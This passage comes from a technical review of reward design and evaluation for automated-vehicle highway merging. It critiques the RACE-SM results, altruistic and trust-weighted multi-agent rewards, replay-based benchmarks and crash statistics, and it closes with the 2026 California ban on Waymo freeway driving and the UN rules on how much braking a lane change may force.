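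The preference switches at an angle of about 6°, far below π/4 (45°). The two weights are equal at π/4, which Poots describes as weighting all parties evenly. But the ego vehicle's utility differs by only 0.15 between the two merges, while the neighbours' utility differs by 4.3, so the neighbours' utility determines the preference at any angle above a few degrees. An experiment with angles of 0, 45° and 90° therefore skips the range in which the preference changes. An angle in one paper also can't be compared with the same angle in another, because its effect depends on how each designer scales the two utilities.

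The neighbours' utility has no term for braking, and its penalties don't match how strongly the simulated drivers brake. In merge A, the penalty for being 5 m off-centre is nearly twice the penalty for being 2 m/s too slow. With the IDM values used for the two merges, however, the 2 m/s adds about 1.2 m/s² to the follower's braking and the 5 m adds only about 0.8 m/s². The 40 m rule also makes the penalty jump. In merge B, the vehicle could be 7.5 m off-centre with no penalty, but slightly beyond that it would lose about 3.5 points.

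The reward term for gap length has no upper limit. An IDM follower would brake only about 0.1 m/s² less if the car merged into a 300 m gap instead of a 200 m one. Yet at π/4 the reward makes it worth waiting more than three seconds for the longer gap. Such gaps are rare in this traffic, so the flaw probably did little harm.

### Results at the three angles

Poots tested each policy on 100 merges in medium traffic, counting hard braking by any party as a conflict and calculating time to collision (TTC) at the moment of merging.

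| | SVO 0 | SVO π/4 | SVO π/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Conflicts | 9% | 2% | 7% |
| Average speed when merging | 21.4 m/s | 24.1 m/s | 24.7 m/s |
| TTC with the leader under 10 s | 0% | 3% | 9% |
| TTC with the follower under 10 s | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Off-centre merges | 19% | 6% | 36% |

The policy at π/4 had the fewest conflicts and off-centre merges. The selfish policy tended to pull out in front of faster cars, at a bad position in the gap. The altruistic policy too often merged at a higher speed than the vehicle ahead, because nothing in its reward discouraged that, and then had to brake. The ego vehicle braked hard in four of this policy's seven conflicts. Poots concludes that a reward has to account for the surrounding vehicles as well as the ego vehicle.

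The numbers are small, however. By Fisher's exact test, two equally good policies would produce a split at least as uneven as nine conflicts against two about 6% of the time, which is suggestive but just misses the usual 5% threshold. The evidence for a difference between π/4 (two conflicts) and π/2 (seven) is weaker, with a corresponding probability of about 17%. The evidence for a difference in off-centre merges between the selfish and the prosocial policy (19 against 6) is stronger, with a probability of about 1%. But the policy is rewarded directly for being near the centre, so this result mainly shows that it learned what it was rewarded for.

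Poots counts a merge as off-centre if *c* divided by *G* is greater than 0.5, but no vehicle inside a gap can be more than half the gap's length from its centre. The calculation probably used half the gap instead, in which case the count covers merges where the vehicle was closer to a neighbouring car than to the centre. Many of the altruistic policy's off-centre merges may have been harmless, because its reward ignores position when both gaps are longer than 40 m.

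The results table and the text also disagree about TTC. According to the table, 3% of the prosocial policy's merges had a TTC under 10 s with the leader and none with the follower. The text reverses these figures. A second table, with results by traffic density, agrees with the first, so the text is probably wrong. Under the selfish policy, 5% of merges had a TTC under 10 s with the follower. If the text is right, the prosocial policy reduced that share only to 3%, and the drop could easily be chance.

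### Why was the selfish policy slow?

Apart from avoiding crashes and not outrunning its leader, the selfish policy only had to maximise its own speed, yet it merged at a lower speed than the other two. A vehicle that starts at 13 m/s and accelerates at 3 m/s² over the 75 m taper reaches almost 25 m/s before it can merge. Discounting doesn't justify merging sooner at a lower speed, because at 21.4 m/s one more step of full acceleration raises the score by 1.4%, while the delay lowers it by 1%. A policy that had fully learned its reward would keep accelerating until it matched its leader's speed. It would sometimes have to slow down to get behind a car alongside, but the other policies faced the same kind of traffic and averaged more than 24 m/s.

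Poor training may therefore explain part of the gap. For the selfish policy, merging at 26 m/s instead of 21.4 m/s adds only 0.35 points, while a crash subtracts 20, so the incentive to speed up was weak and probably hard to learn. For the prosocial policy, each extra metre per second adds about six times as much while the merging car is slower than the follower, because the speed also counts in the neighbours' utility.

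This leaves two explanations for the fall in conflicts. The prosocial policy may have caused fewer conflicts because its reward includes other drivers, or because it had a stronger incentive to reach highway speed, which also helps other drivers. In Tang and Hu's theory of merging, slow merges do by far the most harm to traffic flow, and a designer could discourage them without adding a social term to the reward. Testing a selfish policy with a heavier weight on its own speed would separate the two explanations, but Poots did not do this. The paper also does not report results from several training runs at the same angle, which would show how much the policies vary by chance.

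The selfish reward also makes some risk worthwhile. Merge A is worth 1.85 and merge B 1.48, so with a crash penalty of 20 the policy should accept a crash probability of up to 1.7% to save the three seconds. The one crash in 100 merges is consistent with this limit.

### Easy, medium and hard traffic

Poots tested the prosocial policy at two more densities, again with 100 merges each.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
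|---|---|---|---|
| Right lane, vehicles an hour | 405 | 810 | 1,013 |
| Left lane, vehicles an hour | 90 | 180 | 225 |
| Collisions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Conflicts | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Average speed when merging | 23.4 m/s | 24.1 m/s | 23.3 m/s |
| TTC with the follower under 10 s | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Off-centre merges | 6% | 6% | 2% |

The results barely change with density, and Poots takes this as a sign that the behaviour is robust. But even the hard setting has less traffic in both lanes than training did. The drivers in the right lane were also more cooperative than in training, so the policy was never tested in harder conditions than it was trained in. At 1,013 vehicles an hour and 26 m/s, the average gap is about 87 m, roughly the size of the gap in merge A. Tang and Hu put the largest flow of a lane on Interstate 80 at 1,538 vehicles an hour, so these tests provide little evidence about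 crowded traffic, where a merge can disrupt the vehicles upstream most.

None of the 100 merges at π/4 in medium traffic ended in a collision, but the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3%. Pooling the three traffic densities lowers this upper limit to about 1%.

This uncertainty undermines the comparison with earlier work. Poots lists collision rates of 0% for RACE-SM, Lubars and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues; 0.51% for a game-theoretic planner by K. Liu and colleagues; and 4.2% for Triest and colleagues. Poots concludes that RACE-SM matches or surpasses the others. However, the three zeros come from three different simulated roads, and the two higher rates come from recorded traffic. Lin and colleagues recorded no collisions in about 19,000 merges for each policy, which puts the true rate below 0.02%. Comparing the rewards themselves would require training a policy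 with each one on the same road and counting conflicts as well as collisions.

RACE-SM's evidence is narrower than its general criticism of the field. In one simulator, a policy trained with a reward that counted only the merging car disturbed other drivers more often than one whose reward also counted the car's two neighbours. Neither the reward nor the results include the cars further back. The paper also counts a conflict the same way whether the follower or the merging car brakes, and Poots gives no threshold for hard braking.

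### Mainline cars that open a gap

In the 2021 experiments by Toghi's group, the automated cars are already on the highway, and a human-driven or automated vehicle tries to join from the ramp. It can merge only if several automated cars work together, with one slowing down to hold back the traffic behind it while others speed up to make room.

*Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021), which Poots cites, gives each automated car separate weights for its own trip, for other automated cars ("cooperation") and for human drivers ("sympathy"). The sympathy part counts each human driver's speed, with less weight the further away the driver is, and adds a bonus when the ramp vehicle has merged.

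In 3,000 test runs, cooperation alone let the ramp vehicle merge nearly every time when it was automated. When a human drove it, most merges failed unless the automated cars also had the sympathy term. This is direct evidence that rewards shared only among automated vehicles, such as the one used by Chen and colleagues, can leave human drivers unable to merge.

Changing the weights also changed how the cars helped the ramp vehicle merge. A strongly sympathetic car slowed down and blocked the cars behind it until the ramp vehicle had merged safely. A weakly sympathetic car braked at first, then sped up and passed the ramp vehicle. Both let the vehicle merge, but the strongly sympathetic car lost more progress. Intermediate weights gave the best overall results. Toghi and colleagues had expected this, because too much altruism can keep a car from learning basic driving skills.

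Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, replaced the three weights with angles:

$$R = r_{\text{own}}\cos\varphi + \left(R_{\text{AV}}\sin\theta + R_{\text{HV}}\cos\theta\right)\sin\varphi$$

The angle φ sets how much weight a car gives to other vehicles, and θ divides that weight between automated vehicles ($R_{\text{AV}}$) and human-driven ones ($R_{\text{HV}}$). The researchers set θ to π/4 to favor neither group. They then trained a large set of policies with different values of φ and chose the one with the fewest crashes and failed merges. Its φ again lay between 0 and π/2. This search was finer than the one in RACE-SM, which tried three angles.

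Each scene had four automated and 20 human-driven cars, and the researchers ran 2,000 tests with a wider range of starting conditions than in training. They compared a group in which all the automated cars were altruistic with one in which only the car that had to open the gap was altruistic.

| Human-driven ramp vehicle | Merge failed | Crash | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One altruistic car | 74.4% | 74.5% | 268.5 m |
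| All automated cars altruistic | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334.4 m |

The gap is too large to be chance, but the scenes were designed so that no single car could make the merge possible. The experiment therefore shows that coordination matters when it is necessary, but doesn't show how often real roads require it. The crash rate and the failed-merge rate also measure nearly the same thing, because vehicles in this simulator can't stop, and a ramp vehicle that fails to merge hits the barrier at the end and counts as a crash. A search that gives equal weight to crashes and failed merges therefore mostly counts failed merges twice.

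Toghi and colleagues considered how slowing to help a car merge affects the cars behind. Both automated and human-driven cars travelled further on average when the automated cars were altruistic, even though one of them had slowed a group of cars down. They argue that the slowing reaches only a limited number of cars, because the line behind can bunch up and stretch out. But the averages include runs with failed merges and crashes, which were far more common when the automated cars were egoistic, so they don't isolate the delay to the cars directly behind the one that brakes.

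The bonus for a successful merge is about ten times larger than the other parts of the reward and drives most of what the cars learn. At φ = 0 a mainline car gets no share of it, so the comparison between egoistic and altruistic cars is largely between cars that are not rewarded for letting someone in and cars that are. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic*, found the same advantage with a different algorithm, but compared only the angles 0 and π/4.

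Details of training can matter as much as the weights. In the tests with the three separate weights, four types of neural network learned the same task, and their crash rates in the most varied traffic ranged from 4.8% to 78.9%. Tuning the networks and the reward took about 4,650 hours of GPU time. This is another reason for caution with RACE-SM, where the result for each angle may come from a single run with default settings.

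### How many cars have to be considerate?

An automated car that gives weight to other drivers can also fail to help because those drivers respond to what it does. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) analyses this mathematically for weaving ramps, where an on-ramp and an off-ramp lie close together. Cars passing through in the outer lane can stay there, among the vehicles entering and leaving, or move to the inner lane. Human drivers choose the lane that is quicker for them, while the automated cars choose lanes to reduce everyone's delay.

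In this model, total delay never rises as the share of automated cars grows, but it falls only at certain thresholds and stays flat in between. Delay is flat there because, if a few automated cars move to the inner lane, the outer lane gets faster and human drivers who would have moved over stay, which restores the old balance. Delay falls only once there are too few human drivers to cancel out the automated cars' choices. The model also gives drivers SVO angles, which shift the thresholds.

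The study involves no learning and no merging policy, so its result can't be transferred directly to on-ramp merging. But it is a reason to test a social weight at more than one share of automated vehicles, because a weight that seems useless at 5% might work at 30%.

### Weights that change during the drive

Some newer merging systems don't fix the weight in advance. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-MARL*, train connected automated cars with the reward

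$$R_i = (1-\lambda_i)\,R_i^{\text{self}} + \lambda_i\,R_i^{\text{coop}}$$

where $R_i^{\text{coop}}$ is an average of the rewards of nearby vehicles. Each vehicle's own reward covers its gap to the car in front, its jerk and how far it is from its desired speed. If the follower is among those vehicles, the jerk that a merge forces on it enters the reward, which it does not in RACE-SM.

The weight λ depends on trust, *T*, a number between 0 and 1 that rises when another vehicle's behaviour helps the car reach its goal and falls when it doesn't. λ is zero when *T* is below a threshold τ, and (*T* − τ)/(1 − τ) when it is above. For example, with a threshold of 0.5 and a trust of 0.8, λ is 0.6. If each unhelpful step cuts trust by a fifth, three such steps reduce trust to 0.41 and λ to zero.

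Giving more weight to drivers who help is reciprocity, which differs from consideration. A follower who keeps driving at 26 m/s does nothing to help the ramp car, so the ramp car would come to give that driver little or no weight and could cut in with little or no loss of reward. Pan and colleagues report better safety, efficiency and comfort across a range of densities and shares of automated cars. These results are hard to use as evidence about altruism because the weight changes along with the neighbours' behaviour.

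*A Cascading Cooperative Multi-agent Framework for On-ramp Merging Control* (2025) also splits the reward into a weighted part for the ego vehicle and a cooperative part for the efficiency and safety of traffic. A large language model adjusts the reward to driving styles and traffic density. *Autonomous driving decision making strategies* (2025) describes a method for highway-env that adapts to regional driving etiquette. It reports that the method has fewer conflicts with human drivers than ordinary reinforcement learning, with similar efficiency for the ego vehicle.

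### Charging a car for the delay it causes

RACE-SM uses gap and speed as a stand-in for the harm to other drivers. In a simulator, one can measure the harm itself by running the same traffic again without the automated car. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, did this for cars that choose among four routes through a city. The reward of car *i* is

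$$r_i = -e_i - \beta\, m_i, \qquad m_i = \sum_{j \ne i}\left(e_j - e_j^{-i}\right)$$

where $e_i$ is its own travel time and $e_j^{-i}$ is the travel time of car *j* when car *i* is absent. The marginal cost $m_i$ is therefore the total delay that the car imposes on everyone else, and β sets how much that delay counts.

The simulation covered the German city of Ingolstadt with 1,035 vehicles. At first all the drivers were human, and they repeated their trips for 300 days until their choices settled. Then 40% of them switched to automated cars, which trained for 10,000 simulated days. The changes in travel time below are measured from before the switch to a 100-day test after training.

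| Weight β | Human-driven cars | Automated cars | All cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% longer | 3.7% shorter | 0.5% shorter |
| 0.1 | 1.1% longer | 3.8% shorter | 0.9% shorter |
| 0.2 | about 1.0% longer | about 2.5% shorter | about 0.4% shorter |

Giving other people's delay a tenth of the weight of the car's own removed about a third of the harm to human drivers. The automated cars gained slightly, but by much less than the variation between the three training runs, so this is best treated as no change. An earlier study of the same reward, *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (2025), found shorter travel times for both the whole system and the automated cars in a smaller test, with ten automated cars among 111.

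At β = 0.2, however, the whole system did slightly worse than with selfish cars, and at 0.5 the automated cars and the system did worse again. This is surprising because at β = 1 a car's reward reflects exactly the total time that its trip adds for everyone, including itself, so a car that had learned perfectly would choose the best route for the city, given what the others do. The likely problem is again training. The marginal cost adds up small changes across a thousand other trips, many of which have little to do with the car's choice, and a larger β gives this noise more influence on what the car learns. The finding that a moderate weight works best, which Poots and Toghi and colleagues also report, may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of learning with a high weight, and it doesn't prove that more consideration is bad for traffic.

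None of the merging rewards described so far uses such a marginal cost, but it would suit the problem. It would cover the tenth car back as well as the first, and a designer wouldn't have to guess how many metres off-centre equal one metre per second. The run without the merging car doesn't depend on how that car drives, so subtracting its result removes noise without changing which merge scores best. The method needs an extra simulation per merge. Psarou and colleagues needed 4.1 million extra simulations of a whole city, and cut the total by about 40% by applying the marginal cost only to the 40% of automated cars whose choices affected traffic most. Simulating three kilometres of highway for a minute or two would take far less computation.

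In the same experiment, when only the most influential 10% of the automated cars were penalized for the delay they caused, their own trips became 0.2% longer than before the switch, while the trips of the selfish automated cars became 4.2% shorter. Human drivers' trips went from 1.7% longer to 1.5% longer. A buyer who could choose between the two settings would have a reason to pick the selfish one.

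## Evidence from recorded traffic and public roads

Recordings show real drivers, rather than simulated ones that follow a formula, but only as they behaved on the day of filming. Several of the studies described so far use recordings from the Next Generation Simulation programme (NGSIM), which logged vehicles on US Highway 101 and Interstate 80 ten times a second around rush hour.

### Recorded cars do not brake

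Triest and colleagues, whose learned policy picks a gap and leaves the driving to a simple controller, extracted 402 merges from these recordings and kept 127 for testing. In each test, they put the learned vehicle in place of the human driver who had merged. They deleted the cars behind it on the ramp, and the other cars near the merge repeated their recorded paths without reacting to it. They acknowledge that neighbouring vehicles "do not necessarily respond to the ego-vehicle". The policy crashed in 4.2% of the tests, or about five merges.

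Replaying recorded traffic cannot measure the braking a merge imposes, because the follower decelerates exactly as it would have without the learned vehicle and the difference is always zero. Unless it crashes, a policy that cuts in 3 m ahead of a follower has the same measured effect on braking as one that waits for a 100 m gap.

The collision rate is also distorted in two directions. It includes some crashes that a human follower would have avoided by braking. But the recorded follower had already made room for the human who merged, so a policy that merges at about the same place and time looks safe partly because that gap is already there.

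Triest and colleagues also trained a policy that chose its own accelerations and received estimates of how cooperative each driver was, an idea taken from Bouton and colleagues. It crashed in 60.0% of the tests, whereas Bouton and colleagues' policy had crashed in about 0.6% of merges among simulated drivers who could yield. Triest and colleagues attribute the poor result to the complexity of real driving. Another reason may be that the drivers in their tests could not yield, which would make estimates of who will yield useless.

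Replay is still useful because, in a merge without a crash, the follower did not have to do anything beyond what it did in the recording. That is a stricter test than most simulators use. The gap and the speed difference at the moment of merging are also valid measurements, and a researcher could use them to calculate how hard a real follower would probably have braked, but Triest and colleagues report only collision rates. They also chose the settings for each learned method by its results on the 127 test merges, so the 4.2% is probably a little optimistic.

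### Drivers who differ from the ones in training

Lin, Xie and Liu's 2024 study kept simulated drivers that react, but varied their behaviour. Each time a car entered the road, the program drew seven of its driving parameters at random from normal distributions. Five belong to the IDM (preferred speed, time gap, acceleration, braking and the exponent δ), and two set how eagerly the driver changes lanes and how small a gap the driver accepts. The time gap, for example, ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 s around the usual 1 s.

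Lin, Xie and Liu trained one policy in ordinary IDM traffic, one in this randomised traffic and one in LimSim, a simulator whose cars plan smooth paths around each other. They then tested each policy on 1,000 merges in all three kinds of traffic. The table gives the share of merges that each policy failed to complete without a collision.

| Tested in | Trained in ordinary traffic | Trained in LimSim | Trained in randomised traffic |
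|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IDM traffic | 1.5% | 23.6% | 8.4% |
| LimSim | 4.8% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Randomised traffic | 44.0% | 33.3% | 0.7% |

Each policy did well in the traffic it had trained in, but the policy trained in ordinary traffic failed nearly thirty times as often when the drivers varied. Preferred speeds averaged 8.33 m/s in both kinds of traffic, and the random speeds had a standard deviation of only 0.33 m/s, or about 1.2 km/h. That small spread caused most of the extra failures, perhaps because uniform speeds keep the gaps on the mainline steady as the ego vehicle approaches.

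More traffic widened the difference. As the rate of arriving cars in LimSim rose by about 60%, failures rose from 4.1% to 8.1% for the policy trained only in ordinary traffic and stayed under 2% for the one trained in randomised traffic with varied drivers. But in ordinary traffic, the policy trained in randomised traffic failed more than five times as often as the other.

The implication for courtesy is discouraging. The reward penalizes the follower's braking, so the policy learns which merges make an IDM driver brake, but a driver with other habits brakes in other merges. In merge B, for instance, changing the IDM values cut the follower's braking from 0.9 to 0.2 m/s². The published results leave out the follower's braking, so nobody knows whether the policy's courtesy carried over. A crash loses 1 point, while a step of moderate braking by the follower loses about 0.01, so the reward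 teaches collision avoidance more strongly. Even so, collision avoidance did not carry over reliably, and I would be surprised if courtesy had carried over better.

Randomisation changes only the numbers in the formula, so the simulated drivers still react almost at once and never get distracted.

### A benchmark that swaps the other drivers

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) presents BehaviorBench, a test that starts from real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and puts the vehicle under test among drivers of several types. One test set has 1,000 scenes chosen for heavy interaction, such as merges, blocked lanes and unprotected turns, and another has 1,000 scenes chosen at random. Neither set is specific to ramps.

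The learned policy in the benchmark trained by self-play, with copies of it controlling all the vehicles in a scene. Training ran for 100 billion steps, counting each vehicle's steps separately. The policy received a reward for reaching the destination and penalties for crashing or leaving the road.

| Other drivers | At-fault crashes, interactive scenes | At-fault crashes, random scenes | Destination reached, interactive scenes |
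|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the policy | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96.9% |
| IDM | 4.0% | 1.4% | 80.2% |
| SMART, a model trained to imitate people | 4.6% | 1.7% | 81.5% |
| Learned drivers set to be cautious | 5.1% | 3.3% | 69.6% |
| Replayed recordings | 21.2% | 9.5% | 63.7% |

The same policy has a crash rate of 0.5% or 21.2%, depending only on how the other cars are driven. The first row alone would make the task look nearly solved. Poots compares RACE-SM, which had no collisions among IDM drivers, with the policy of Triest and colleagues, which had a 4.2% collision rate in replay. That difference is weak evidence of which merging policy is better, because in the benchmark, moving one policy from IDM traffic to replay multiplied its crashes by five.

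Part of that jump must come from replayed cars that fail to brake when a person would. But a cautious rule-based planner in the same scenes went only from 1.7% to 3.1%, so replay does not punish every driving style equally. The learned policy probably relied more on other drivers to get out of its way. (The planner paid for its caution, reaching its destination in only about a quarter of the interactive scenes.)

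Among cautious drivers, the policy crashed slightly more often than among IDM drivers and reached its destination less often. Distelzweig and colleagues saw cautious drivers wait at the entrance of an intersection until the crossing traffic had gone, and one reversed to make room. Training among assertive copies of itself exposes a policy to few drivers who hesitate. Yan and Liu's jointly trained merging car had a milder form of this problem, slowing to about half its speed among IDM drivers.

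The crash rate against IDM drivers stayed about ten times higher than against copies of the policy, with no steady improvement as training went on. Adding reward terms for comfort and lane keeping widened the difference. These terms all concern the vehicle's own driving, so the experiment does not test whether a term for other drivers would transfer any better. One remedy that seems to work is to give the drivers in training different reward weights, so that some are aggressive and others timid. In the best-known example, GigaFlow, this took 1.6 billion km of simulated driving.

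The benchmark also scores how closely each type of driver resembles the people in the recordings. On a scale where the recordings reach 0.80, IDM drivers score 0.67 in the interactive scenes and SMART drivers 0.74. For speed and acceleration alone, IDM drivers score 0.25, against 0.37 for SMART and 0.50 for the recordings. Researchers need realistic speed and acceleration to measure how hard a follower brakes. SMART drivers learned from people and react to other traffic, so they avoid the worst faults of both the formula and the replay. A merging study could use them to measure imposed braking, but none of those described above did.

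### What crash reports say about the car behind

On public roads, real drivers react, but the figures cited in the merging literature are crash counts. Tian and colleagues reproduce a diagram of 319 rear-end crashes. In 252 of them (79%), a human-driven vehicle hit an automated one, and in the other 67, an automated vehicle hit a human-driven one. Their text omits "rear-end" and presents the 79% as a share of accidents in general, and the diagram's caption credits the wrong paper.

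The counts come from *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), which combined reports to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. The 319 crashes are a subset of 1,099 involving vehicles built to drive themselves. Most of the 1,099 happened on urban streets, and intersections were the next most common location.

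The counts of 252 and 67 don't show whether automated vehicles merge well or badly. A person was often driving. The automated system was in control in 64% of the 252 crashes (about 161) and 28% of the 67 (about 19). The vehicle that was hit was also often stationary. Only 108 of the 252 crashes happened while it was moving, and the system was driving in 62 of those. A merging car is nearly always moving, so at most about 62 of the crashes could be merges by an automated system, and the true number is probably far smaller. The data's "entering traffic lane" category doesn't identify merges, because it covers vehicles pulling out from a parked or stationary position.

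Fault is also hard to determine from the crash counts. A driver who looks at a phone and hits a car waiting at a red light counts the same as one who hits a car that pulled out 5 m ahead. To distinguish the two, the reports behind the counts would need to include the gap and the speed difference just before the crash.

Even without those details, a count of this kind needs a human baseline, since human drivers get hit from behind too. Abdel-Aty and Ding compared crashes of automated vehicles, including those with only driver assistance, with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. Another vehicle had hit the car from behind in 39% of the automated-vehicle crashes and 45% of the human-driven ones. In an earlier comparison, *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017) found the opposite pattern. Rear-end collisions made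 up 62% of early automated-vehicle crashes, against about 30% for conventional vehicles. They warned against concluding that automated vehicles were twice as likely to be hit, and suggested that the share was higher because the technology was preventing other kinds of crash.

Both pairs of figures are shares of crashes, and a share can rise while the number of crashes falls. A crash rate per kilometre on the same kind of road would avoid this problem. Abdel-Aty and Ding judged a direct comparison unworkable because human-driven vehicles so heavily outnumber automated ones, so they compared the circumstances of crashes instead. Crash counts also leave out most of what Poots is concerned with, including Merge A, where the follower brakes at about 3 m/s² but no vehicles collide.

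### Driverless cars on freeways in late 2026

Public data on driverless merges at highway speed could cover only a short period. Walford (2026) reports in *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* that Waymo had tested on California freeways since at least August 2024 and opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Miami and Austin followed. Waymo stopped the rides on its own initiative in May 2026 after vehicles drove into construction zones, and resumed them in late July with new software.

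On 5 November, three Waymo vehicles entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another Waymo tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless vehicles from every freeway in the state, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order stays in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problems. It covers only California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 30 November, Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) still described the rides as paused in all US markets.

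The DMV's stated reason for the order was repeated driving into construction zones where people and equipment were at work. The earlier recall of 3,871 driving systems had the same cause, and the ramps involved were ones in Phoenix where vehicles drove past closure signs. The order is therefore not evidence against the way these vehicles merge. It is not evidence in favour of it either, since regulators act on incidents, and a following driver who has to brake at 3 m/s² does not report one.

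No operator appears to have published how hard the drivers behind its vehicles brake after a merge, or how often they change lanes to avoid the merging vehicle. The data probably exist, because a driverless car has to track the vehicle behind it to merge. An operator could publish the follower's deceleration in the ten seconds after each merge, and the same figure for vehicles behind human drivers who merged at the same ramp at the same hour. About nine or ten months of public service in up to five areas should have produced enough merges for this comparison, which would show more about how considerately driverless cars merge on real roads than any of the results above.

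### How much braking the rules allow

Some road rules already limit the braking that an automated lane change may force on another driver. UN Regulation No. 79, on steering equipment, sets the limit for systems that change lane at the driver's command in the countries that apply it. A lane change is critical, and the system must not start it, if an approaching vehicle in the target lane would have to brake at more than 3 m/s². The calculation gives that driver 0.4 s before braking begins, and requires the distance between the two vehicles never to fall below what the merging vehicle covers in one second. The smallest permitted gap is then

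$$S = 0.4\,(v_F - v) + \frac{(v_F - v)^2}{2 \times 3} + 1 \times v$$

where $v_F$ is the speed of the vehicle behind and *v* that of the vehicle changing lane, both in m/s. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated driving on motorways, uses the same ceiling of 3 m/s² for the lane changes that it has allowed since 2023. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, so neither rule binds Waymo there.

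In merge A the follower drives at 26 m/s and the ego vehicle enters at 24 m/s, so S is 0.8 + 0.7 + 24, or about 25.5 m. The follower has 32.5 m, so the rule allows the merge, even though the IDM follower brakes at 3.1 m/s², just above the ceiling. This is because the regulation, like DRAC, is based only on the braking the follower needs, which here is about 0.26 m/s² to keep one second of distance.

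| Merge into traffic at 26 m/s | Smallest gap the rule allows | IDM braking at that gap |
|---|---|---|
| At 26 m/s | 26 m | 3.0 m/s² |
| At 24 m/s | 25.5 m | 5.1 m/s² |
| At 13 m/s | 46 m | 7.2 m/s² |

The rule does require a much longer gap when the merging vehicle is very slow. When the vehicle is only 2 m/s below matched speed, the required gap is slightly shorter than at matched speed, because the one-second distance shrinks with the merging vehicle's speed. A driver who behaved like the IDM would brake hard at the smallest gap in both cases. A more relaxed driver, willing to accept a one-second gap for a while, would hardly notice the merge at 24 m/s.

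Even so, this limit protects the follower better than some safety filters in the learning literature. At the speeds of merge A, the safe distance of Yan and colleagues is about 12 m with their short reaction time, less than half the distance the regulation requires. A designer could add the regulation's formula to a policy as a filter in a few lines of code. This would prevent the closest cut-ins, but it would still allow merge A and would not account for the cars behind the follower.
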